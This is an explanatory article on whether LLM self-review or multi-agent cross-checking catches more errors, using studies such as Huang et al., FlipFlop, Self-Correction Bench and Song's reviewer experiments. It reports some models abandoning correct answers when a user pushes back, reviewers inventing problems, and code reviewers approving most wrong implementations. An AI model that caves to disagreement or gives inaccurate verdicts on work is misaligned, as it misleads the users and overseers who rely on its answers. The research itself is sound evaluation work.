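# Multi-agent cross-checking versus single-agent self-correction for catching errors

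## What it means for a system to catch an error

Large language models write fluently even when what they write is false, so systems built on them often include a step to check for mistakes before anyone relies on the result. The two broad forms of this check are self-correction, in which a model reviews its own work, and cross-checking, in which other models examine its output or compare it with their own. Both add to the operator's computing costs, and both risk changing answers that were already right. Since at least 2023, researchers have run experiments to test whether several models catch more errors than one.

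Many of these systems are agents, which are language models run in a loop. An agent receives instructions, produces text or an action, gets the result back and continues, often with tools such as a web browser and a memory of earlier steps. It can make mistakes at any step, not only in its final answer. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors in agents' runs, defines an error as an incorrect state of the system that may lead to failure, so an error can be in a file long before it does any damage. The study's examples include misread requirements, wrong tool calls, unsupported assumptions and repeated actions that stall progress.

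### One false figure, five arrangements

Suppose several agents are organising a conference and share a planning document. One of them writes that the hall seats 400 people, but the venue's website lists 240. A second agent starts selling tickets based on the 400 figure, and a third orders lunch for 400.

Under self-review, the agent that wrote the number is prompted to check its own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this intrinsic self-correction when the model relies only on its own abilities. In the case of the hall, the agent rereads a sentence that contains no sign of being wrong. If it opens the venue's website instead, it has external feedback, meaning information that the model did not produce, such as a source document, a test result or a known correct answer. Having external feedback is separate from having more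 agents, though the two are easy to confuse. One agent with a browser may well be better placed to fix the seat count than ten agents without one.

A separate reviewer is another agent that examines the document, either a different model or the same model in a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes a new session, on the grounds that the context in which a model produced a text may stop it from finding the errors in it.

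In majority voting, several agents work out the seat count separately and the system takes the most common answer. This is usually called self-consistency when the votes are repeated samples from one model. Condorcet's jury theorem supports the method, but it assumes that the voters' mistakes are independent. Five agents that all learned the capacity from the same outdated brochure will make the same mistake and vote for 400.

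In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and reasons, revise their own, and then vote or reach agreement. The one agent that answered 240 may persuade the other four, or they may persuade it.

The planning document is a shared record, meaning a document, message history or memory that several agents write to and later read as evidence. Every agent that opens it can object to the seat count of 400. But the lunch order for 400 people now looks like a second source for that number, and agents can come to agree on a false claim (a false consensus). This happened with a false contact list in the AI Village, a public experiment with agents that share a chat and documents.

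### Noticing, locating and repairing

"Catching" the false figure involves three tasks. The first is to notice that something is wrong, perhaps because the ticket sales exceed the capacity on the fire certificate. The second is to locate the fault, which could be in the seat count, the sales total or the certificate. The third is to repair it by changing 400 to 240 and correcting the lunch order based on the wrong figure, while leaving the hire price alone because it was already right.

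*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) defines three terms for worked solutions to maths problems. Detection is judging whether a solution is correct, localisation is identifying the step where the first error occurs, and correction is producing a new solution that reaches the right answer. Focusing on the first error is sensible, since later steps may be wrong only because they build on it.

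A language model can sometimes correct an error that it cannot find. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. They then asked five models to name the faulty step or report that there was none. The best model, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time, on puzzles where human annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly. When the researchers supplied the location of the mistake and had PaLM 2 resume from just before it, the model corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. These models are old, but the distinction between finding and fixing errors is still useful.

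A checker can also fail in two ways, by passing a wrong answer or by flagging a right one. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters judge their own solutions. A single check flagged 68% of the wrong answers and left 67% of the right ones alone. When the researchers ran nine checks and required all nine to flag an answer, the models left 95% of the right answers alone but flagged only 35% of the wrong ones.

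A system can also fix an error without noticing it. In Li's experiment, Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, yet it fixed 43 when told to verify and correct them. That is one small study on older models, but *When to Intervene?* describes the same thing in a web-browsing agent that got past some redundant browsing by carrying on with the task. Its annotators therefore record recognition and recovery separately. The distinction matters more for a project document than for a quiz, because other agents may have acted on the error. An agent that happens to write 240 in the next draft, without registering that 400 was false, has no reason to tell the agent that ordered lunch.

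### The arithmetic of revision

Suppose a system answers a set of questions and then revises each answer once. Call the starting accuracy A. The recovery rate r is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the vulnerability rate v is the share of right answers that become wrong. (Other papers call these correction and corruption, or critique and confidence, with confidence being 1 − v.) After the revision,

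new accuracy = A(1 − v) + (1 − A)r

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong answers that the revision repairs. Subtracting A gives a change of (1 − A)r − Av. Revision therefore helps only if (1 − A)r exceeds Av, or equivalently, if A is below r/(r + v).

If r = 0.15 and v = 0.05, revision is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to break a right one. On 1,000 questions, a system that starts with 500 right answers loses 25 and gains 75, so its accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.55. A system that starts with 800 right loses 40 and gains 30, so its accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.79. The repair and break rates are the same in both cases, but the second system has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to break. The break-even starting accuracy is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75.

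Revision is much less likely to help when accuracy is already high. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the condition for a net gain as r > v × A/(1 − A), and the multiplier A/(1 − A) rises from 3 at an accuracy of 0.75 to 19 at 0.95. At 0.95, a vulnerability rate above 1/19, a little over 5%, makes revision a net loss even if it repairs every wrong answer. Tyen and colleagues noticed the same effect in their results. With the rates they measured on the shuffled objects task, a system at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while a system at 99% would drop to 92.8%.

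A before-and-after score is a poor measure of how well a system revises, because it shows only the net effect of the answers repaired and the answers broken. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tracked individual answers across 29 open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 percentage points on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, but it started at only 17% accuracy. It corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke 19.1% of its right ones. At those rates, revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of about 65%, and a system that started at 80% would lose around eight points. Llama-3.1-70B ended 1.1 points lower after revising its answers to yes/no reading questions, having repaired 122 answers and broken 159.

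Papers often don't report enough to calculate the two rates. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of intrinsic self-correction. Reitich worked backwards from those totals. GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers at first, so it may have repaired anywhere from none to all nine, a recovery rate of 0% to 100%, and broken anywhere from 8 to 17 correct answers.

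This accounting always holds for a fixed set of answers, but predicting the 0.80 case from the 0.50 case assumed that r and v stay constant while A changes. In practice, the things that change A, such as harder questions or a better model, are likely to change r and v too. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), which includes newer models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, right-to-wrong changes stayed at or below 2.1% on SAT questions but reached 13.25% on two much harder benchmarks.

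Reitich tested the assumption directly on arithmetic problems with five depths of nesting. One model received another's worked solution and then solved the problem again. Rates from two batches of problems predicted accuracy on a third to within about 0.8 points on average, as long as the mix of depths stayed the same. When the mix shifted to a single depth, the average error grew to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each depth only cut it to 3.8. The rates also depended heavily on which model received the other's solutions. Given solutions from Mistral, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers and broke 114 of its 419 right ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 of 327 and broke 10 of 173. So r and v depend on the procedure and the questions, and it is a mistake to quote them as properties of a model.

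When a system revises more than once, it again matters whether the rates stay constant. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that if they do, accuracy converges to the break-even point, r/(r + v), wherever it started. With the rates of the example, each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.75, from below (0.50, 0.55, 0.59) or from above (0.80, 0.79, 0.782). The paper's predictions closely matched five rounds of revision on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2.5-7B, under a prompt that asked the question again. Samanta and colleagues instead had the model look for a faulty step and restart from there, and found that the longer the loop ran, the worse the models got at recognising correct answers. Selection may explain some of this decline, since the problems still in the loop after several rounds are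 not typical. Even so, the decline is a reason not to extrapolate from the first round in a system that decides for itself when to stop.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

An arrangement with more agents nearly always makes more attempts, and more attempts help on their own. Even a single model's apparent skill at repair comes partly from trying again. On a shuffled objects task, Tyen and colleagues found that PaLM 2 repaired 44% of its wrong answers when it restarted from the faulty step and 20% when it restarted from a randomly chosen one, which suggests that much of the correction came from the extra attempt.

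A comparison therefore has to give each method the same computing budget. Huang and colleagues reran a well-known debate set-up on the full GSM8K test set, with three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of discussion. Debate scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer, but it used nine responses per question. A majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

Counting responses still understates how much computation debate uses, because debating agents must also read one another's work. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran teams of ten small agents through three rounds and counted tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and more unusual numbers, a debating team of Qwen2.5-7B agents wrote roughly 2,400 tokens per problem, compared with 2,300 for a team whose members never saw one another's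 work. The debating team read 15,800 tokens per problem, compared with 3,100 for the other team.

To show what communication contributes, an experiment needs a control that keeps everything else the same, and fixing the budget alone doesn't provide one. Bertalanič and Fortuna's second team was such a control. It had the same ten agents, rounds, revision prompt and final vote, but its agents did not see their peers' answers. On GSM-Hard, a single agent answering once scored 25.6%, the debating team 58.8%, and the isolated team 61.0%. The isolated team used fewer tokens, but this hardly matters here because it did at least as well. If the debating team had scored higher, either the communication or the extra computation could have been responsible.

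The final vote can also hide changes in individual answers. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), which revises many sampled answers and then takes the most common one, points out that revision may break more individual answers than it repairs without lowering the accuracy of the vote. This can happen when the broken answers are too few to change the majority. Experiments on groups should therefore report what happened to each agent's answer as well as what the group decided.

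A checking step can also look more effective than it is if its prompt includes information that the first prompt left out. Huang and colleagues found this in a task where a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original instruction did not make clear that all of them had to appear, and the feedback step pointed out the missing ones. With these prompts, revision raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the word "ALL" in the first instruction, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in a single reply, and revising that reply lowered coverage to 75.1%.

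## One model reviewing its own answer

The simplest way to add a check is to have the model that wrote an answer review it. In the usual loop, the model answers the question, critiques its answer, and then answers again using the critique, with a separate prompt for each step. The system can stop there or repeat the review on the new answer. A plain answer takes one call to the model, one round of review brings the total to three, and two rounds bring it to five.

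Huang and colleagues give the full text of a run in which self-correction worked. GPT-3.5 had to calculate what Christina will spend on party bags at $2 each. She has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't turn up. The model subtracted the four absentees and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counts the absences twice, and got $18. When prompted to review its answer and find problems, it multiplied 16 by three quarters and got the right total, $24. But in its critique, the model wrongly identified the mistake as the figure of 0.75 bags per guest, which comes straight from the question.

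The same prompt also introduced an error on a question about how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but when prompted to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake in its calculation and changed the answer to a wrong one.

The loop also needs a stopping rule. Some systems run a fixed number of rounds. Others stop when the critique finds nothing wrong, which some of the prompts in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tell the critic to report as "No errors found". A system can also stop when a check outside the model, such as a passing test, confirms the answer. This keeps the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, and the early dispute about self-correction was largely over whether experiments had included such a check.

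### With and without the answer key

The papers introducing RCI and Reflexion, two early self-correction methods, reported large gains on reasoning questions. Huang and colleagues pointed out that both methods used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so self-correction ended as soon as the model's answer was right. They reproduced the gains with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM8K, on CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine several facts. They then repeated the tests without the correct answers, so whether an answer was kept depended on the model's own review. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

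| Model and benchmark | First answer | Up to two rounds, with labels | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

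When labels limit revision to wrong answers, the model can't change a right one, so the vulnerability rate is zero and accuracy can't fall. Each request to revise also implies that the current answer is wrong, which helps a lot on a multiple-choice question. With five options, a model that rules out its first choice and makes two different random guesses among the rest will find the right answer half the time. GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its wrong answers on CommonSenseQA, which is not much better than guessing this way.

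When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers without labels, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by almost 38 points in one round, so it must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this benchmark often look relevant, and that asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

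The leading request to "find problems" doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy. Three other wordings, including one that told the model its answer could be either correct or incorrect, also lowered the accuracy of both GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. After one round on GSM8K, Llama-2 had lost between 4 and 18.5 points, while GPT-4-Turbo had lost between 0.5 points (one answer in the 200-question sample) and 3.5 points.

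### How good a fault-finder has to be

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Tyen and colleagues tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them, and also attributed failed self-correction to difficulty finding the mistakes. To fix a mistake without any critique, they sampled up to eight replacements for the faulty step until one differed from the original, then let the model continue from there.

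More thorough checking did not make GPT-4 reliable at finding mistakes. It located the first mistake (or correctly reported none) in 39.8% of solutions when it gave one verdict on the whole solution, and in 52.9% when it gave a yes or no for each step. When it had to reason about each step before giving its verdict, the figure dropped to 43.4%. The more elaborate checks raised more false alarms on solutions that contained no mistake, which Tyen and colleagues attribute to each extra judgement being another chance to flag something.

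They also estimated how accurate a fault-finder would need to be by giving PaLM 2 a mixture of true locations and random wrong ones. For most of the five tasks, the recovery rate exceeded the vulnerability rate once about 60% to 70% of the locations were right. This threshold is lenient, because a recovery rate just above the vulnerability rate helps only a system that starts at about 50% accuracy or below. GPT-4 did not reach the threshold on average. The researchers also trained a small classifier on four of the tasks and tested it on the remaining one. It beat a much larger model with a three-example prompt on four of the five tasks, but its best score, 37.7%, was also below the threshold.

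The results on how often correct answers became wrong are unreliable, because the sample for most tasks contained only 45 solutions with a correct final answer. The result on how often wrong answers were corrected is more reliable, because each task had at least 255 wrong answers.

### A challenge with no information in it

If a model can't tell whether its answer is right, its decision to revise may depend on how the request sounds. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Are You Sure?* with their FlipFlop experiment. A model answers a classification question, and a simulated user then challenges the answer, whether or not it is right. If the model's reply doesn't make clear whether it has changed its answer, the user asks for a final answer. The researchers ran 67,640 of these conversations with ten models, seven tasks and five wordings of the challenge.

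The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. All ten models lost accuracy. Claude V1.3 lost 35.1 points, GPT-3.5-Turbo 19.7 and GPT-4 6.4. (Laban and colleagues contrast this with research on exams, in which students typically gain marks by changing answers after careful reflection.)

Accuracy fell by 8.1 points after "Are you sure?" and by 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?" The longer version expresses disagreement as well as asking for a second look. A claim that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong lowered accuracy by about as much. The 17-point average drop therefore reflects deference to the user as well as self-review, and the drop after "Are you sure?" alone is a better guide to the effect of a review prompt.

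All ten models flipped wrong answers more often than right ones, so they could partly distinguish between them. The difference was large for GPT-4, which flipped 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. It still lost accuracy because about 88% of its initial answers were right. At those rates, it would lose about nine percentage points from flipping right answers and gain only about three and a half from flipping wrong ones, even if every flip of a wrong answer produced the right one.

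### The same error in two places

A model that leaves a mistake alone may lack the knowledge to fix it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by showing a model the same error in two places. In the external condition, the error is in the user's message. In the internal condition, the experimenter writes the error into the beginning of the model's own reply and lets the model continue. The question is also the same, so the conditions differ only in the marker that assigns the text to the user or to the model. A model that fixes the error in the user's message but ignores it in its own reply must have had the knowledge to fix it.

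The measure of this gap is the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model ends up with the right answer despite the error. A value of 0 means that the position of the error makes no difference, and a value of 1 means that the model never recovers from errors in its own reply. (If it never recovers from errors in the user's message either, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.)

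The benchmark has three sets of errors. The easiest contains 286 trivial errors, such as the claim that the letter after A is C. Another has 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The hardest has 448 solutions to difficult maths problems, with real errors made by a language model other than the one being tested.

Across the three sets, 14 open models without special reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table below gives their percentage accuracy on the hardest set and the blind spots calculated from Tsui's figures. The last column shows the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply.

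| Model | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Blind spot | Own reply plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.9 | 24.6 | 32 | 46.0 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 71.0 | 45.5 | 36 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5 | 47.5 | 39 | 77.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 58.0 | 26.3 | 55 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.6 | 34.8 | 56 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.5 | 25.4 | 64 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 15.4 | 75 | 43.8 |
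| Qwen3-30B | 77.9 | 19.4 | 75 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.6 | 14.1 | 76 | 44.2 |
| phi-4 | 71.4 | 9.2 | 87 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1 | 2.0 | 89 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 8.3 | 89 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 65.8 | 5.8 | 91 | 32.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 49.6 | 1.6 | 97 | 27.0 |

For some models, the gap remained even on easy questions. Qwen3-14B recovered from only 0.4% of the trivial errors in its own replies, while Llama-4-Scout recovered from 97.6%. Experimenters can't write the start of a reply for most closed models, but Tsui could test two from Anthropic. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 fixed 99.7% of the trivial errors in a user's message but 42.7% of those in its own reply.

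The word "Wait" cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, even though it contains no information about the problem. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. This is the best evidence that the model already had the ability to correct the error, since its weights, the question and the error all stayed the same.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for a model to imitate produce error-free ones, and the typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no words like "Wait" or "Hmm", compared with a median of 170 in one large set of examples written by reasoning models. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the GSM8K errors, its accuracy when the error was in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Over 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so the improvement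 is unlikely to have come from learning more maths.

Tsui also compared the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last word of an error when the error was in the user's message and when it was in the model's own reply. Shifting Llama's activations towards the "user" state raised its accuracy on GSM8K errors in its own replies from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

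The benchmark results are of limited use for judging real systems because every item contains an error. They show how well a model recovers from wrong answers, but not how likely it is to abandon right ones. A model that has just written "Wait" is likely to change something, and the FlipFlop results suggest that it could replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The other limit is that the models did not make these errors themselves. Tsui also collected mistakes that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes in a user message. The models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the questions. The rest may have been beyond their knowledge. The 64.5% therefore measures how much position matters for errors that a model is able to fix, not the share of natural errors that a change of position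 would repair. In the conference hall example, the agent that wrote 400 seats won't correct the figure to 240 by writing "Wait" if it has never seen the venue's real capacity.

### Where a second pass now helps and where it hurts

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* retested the ordinary review loop in 2026 with five newer models. When results were pooled across the models, self-corrected answers scored higher than first answers on every benchmark, but the gains depended heavily on the task.

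The clearest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must find true or false values for variables so that every clause in a formula holds. Checking such values is much easier than finding them. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% correct to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%.

Claude Haiku 4.5's revision rates also varied widely by task. On SAT, it corrected about 74% of its wrong answers and made none of its right ones wrong. On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but made about 38% of its right ones wrong, and its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

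The researchers had two other models rate 23 kinds of task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard by how much reasoning they need and how easy their answers are to verify. Tasks with higher ratings tended to gain more, with correlations of 0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for verifiability. "Who lives in which house" logic puzzles gained 16.2 points on average. Film recommendations, which scored near the bottom on both ratings, lost 4.3 points.

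The worst case of needless revision came in Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a single-word clue to steer a partner toward certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its clues on review, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Frequent revision doesn't fully explain the drop, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and improved. But a model that changes nearly every clue isn't using the review to tell good clues from bad ones.

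These gains probably overstate what self-review adds. The study compared revised answers only with first answers, not with voting over the same number of calls. For the open-ended questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine" and required an exact string or number, while the revision prompt invited reasoning. Some of the improvement may come from letting the model reason, which would also help explain why tasks that need more reasoning improved more. Only the second SAT prompt included an instruction to check each clause one by one. Huang and colleagues found the same mismatch between prompts in the concept-coverage task.

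The success on SAT also isn't a strong reason to use a language model as the checker, because a few lines of ordinary code can check every clause without error. Self-review is more valuable when an answer is easy to verify but nobody has written the code to do it, such as checking whether a seating plan or travel itinerary meets its constraints.

### Models trained to reason at length

The models in the 2023 experiments mostly wrote a short solution without revising it along the way. Newer reasoning models learn to reason at length before they answer, often through training that rewards correct final answers. This reasoning can include false starts and corrections, so much of the review happens before the model gives its answer.

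On Tsui's benchmark, reasoning models had a small blind spot and sometimes a negative one, meaning that they did better when the error was in their own reply. Qwen3 offers the cleanest comparison because the same model can run with or without its thinking mode. Averaged over the three sets of errors, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of errors in its own reply without thinking and 89.4% with it. Adding "Wait" in the non-thinking mode raised the rate to 79.3%. DeepSeek's ordinary V3 model reached 56.7%, or 90.2% with "Wait", and its reasoning model R1 reached 90.8%. After a GSM8K error, the reasoning model QwQ-32B began with "Wait" in 72.5% of cases.

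Reasoning training doesn't remove the blind spot everywhere. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on R1's reasoning, had a blind spot of only 0.5% on the hardest set but 49% on the trivial errors. The experimenter inserted these errors too, so the results show that reasoning models are much more likely to correct their own text, but not whether they can recognise subtle mistakes they made themselves.

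A separate review after a model has finished reasoning seems to add little. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, review raised the scores of the Gemini Pro models, which were already strong reasoners, on every benchmark, but usually by only one to three points. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected about 16% of its wrong answers and changed about 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score rose by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points, and only because it had started with nearly twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At a starting accuracy of 50%, the same rates would have lowered its score by more than five points.

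The 2023 finding that a review prompt lowers accuracy no longer holds as a general rule, but the explanation for it, that models are poor judges of their own answers, has held up better. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in three small models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Self-correction made the models' text less toxic, but they could not reliably pick out the less toxic of two of their own responses. Reasoning training has made models far better at correcting errors they recognise, but they still struggle to recognise errors on the hardest questions.

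## Reviewers with a fresh context, a different model or outside evidence

A reviewer can differ from the writer in what it has already read, which model it runs on and what it can look up. Most systems that add a reviewer change all three at once, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Tae-Eun Song varied the first two in a series of small experiments on one set of texts. Larger studies of agents on long tasks examine reviewers that can also open files and run programs.

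### The same model in a new session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song tested whether a model finds more errors when it sees only the finished text, in a new session.

For the test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days, and another credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created. Claude reviewed each text three times under each of four arrangements, for a total of 360 reviews.

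Scoring a reviewer takes two numbers. Precision is the share of its findings that are real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that it finds. Suppose a text contains five errors and a reviewer reports eight problems, two of them real. Its precision is 2/8, or 25%, and its recall is 2/5, or 40%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 here is about 31%. A reviewer that reported 40 problems and caught all five errors would have perfect recall but a precision of only 12.5%, and its F1 would be 22%. Flagging everything therefore leads to a low score. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

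| What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished text only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Original session | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| New session, text and original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Original session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

None of these reviewers performed well. When Claude saw only the finished text, it reported an average of 4.5 problems per text, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. The scoring counts every other report as a false alarm, though some may have been genuine faults.

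In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that the new session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking was the same in every run. But Song had tested only the first run for significance, and in the revised version the new session ranked first only in that run. Its F1 was 37.2% in the first run, 25.0% in the second and 23.7% in the third. Song also discarded one run of ordinary self-review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so there was no way to confirm that a model had produced them.

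After these corrections, the new session scores 1.5 points higher than a single self-review, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.26). It would have been significant if the doubtful run had been included (p = 0.043).

The claim that survives is that a review in a new session beats a repeat review in the old one (p = 0.004), but even this doesn't isolate the effect of context. Reviewers in new sessions often wrote in English, while the others wrote in Korean. The prompt specified for the repeat review also told the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, which steers it away from errors it had already found. A model explicitly asked for a review is in a different position from one still writing its answer, so the self-correction blind spot isn't necessarily a reason to expect a bigger benefit from a new session.

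### Reviewing a second time

One review in a new session misses most of the errors, so an obvious next step is to add a second. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Song reused the 30 texts and had Claude review each one, ask the author questions, read the answers and review again, with each step in a separate session.

The second round found more of the errors, raising recall from 52.9% to 60.7%, but it also raised false positives from 5.23 to 8.47 per text. Precision fell from 29.7% to 20.4% and F1 from 37.6% to 30.3%. (These scores are higher than those in the table above because they come from a revised procedure for matching findings to errors.) A second review with no knowledge of the first did worst, with a combined F1 of 26.3%.

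Precision fell partly because the scoring also penalizes repeated mentions of a real error. Without the repeats, precision would still have fallen from about 34% to 26%.

Song argues that the reviewer runs out of real errors and starts inventing them. But almost half of the planted errors were still in the texts after the first round, so the reviewer more likely ran out of errors it could recognise while still being prompted for findings. Some findings weren't about the text at all. In one pilot case, three of the four new findings criticised the author's answers to the reviewer's questions.

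### A reviewer from another company

Repeating the review with the same model may just repeat its weaknesses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reused the texts and the Claude reviews and added 540 reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model reviewed the texts with and without the original request.

For a single review, changing the model made no clear difference. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at 32.3% with the request and 32.1% without it, but neither score was significantly above Claude's 28.6% in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it, so a weaker model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

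The second model looked more useful when Song counted every planted error that either of two reviews had found. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), significantly more than the 64 (42.7%) found by two Claude reviews (p = 0.006). But one GPT-5.4 review alone had also found 64. In the texts where Song could compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of the 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, which is not a significant difference. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different model. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

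The models found partly different errors. Of the 85 errors that the mixed pair found, both reviewers caught 35. Averaged over all runs, two Claude sessions shared 52.2% of the errors that either had found, while a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session shared 46.1%. The difference is modest, and a gap in detection rates can also lower the overlap. The pair comparison also counts only the errors found, and leaves out the false alarms from both reviewers that someone has to sort through.

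The type of text seemed to matter too, although Song did not test this for significance. On code, Claude in a new session had the highest F1, at 40.7%. On tutorials, all six arrangements with an outside model scored higher (30.1% to 42.1%) than all four with Claude (17.4% to 24.5%). Claude had written every text, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.4 would be equally useful on tutorials written by another model or by GPT-5.4 itself.

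A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. Of the 1,995 false alarms from outside models, 187 came from such gaps, according to a keyword count. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool as non-existent, apparently because it did not know about it.

Song's three papers are single-author preprints that have not been peer reviewed, and all rely on the same 30 texts. Song also tried the pair comparison on published data from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of errors in model responses. There, a mixed pair found 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty responses than a same-model pair, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The reviewers in that data date from early 2024 and gave a single verdict on each response instead of listing its errors, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the original one.

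Work on code also suggests that reviewers differ more in strictness than in judgement. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 1,090 pairs of implementations, one wrong and one correct, written by the same author for the same request. Seven models, including all four from Anthropic, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Each reviewer judged both versions correctly in only 4% to 19% of the pairs. Replacing a lenient reviewer with a strict one would catch more errors here, but mainly because the strict one rejects more implementations, both wrong and correct.

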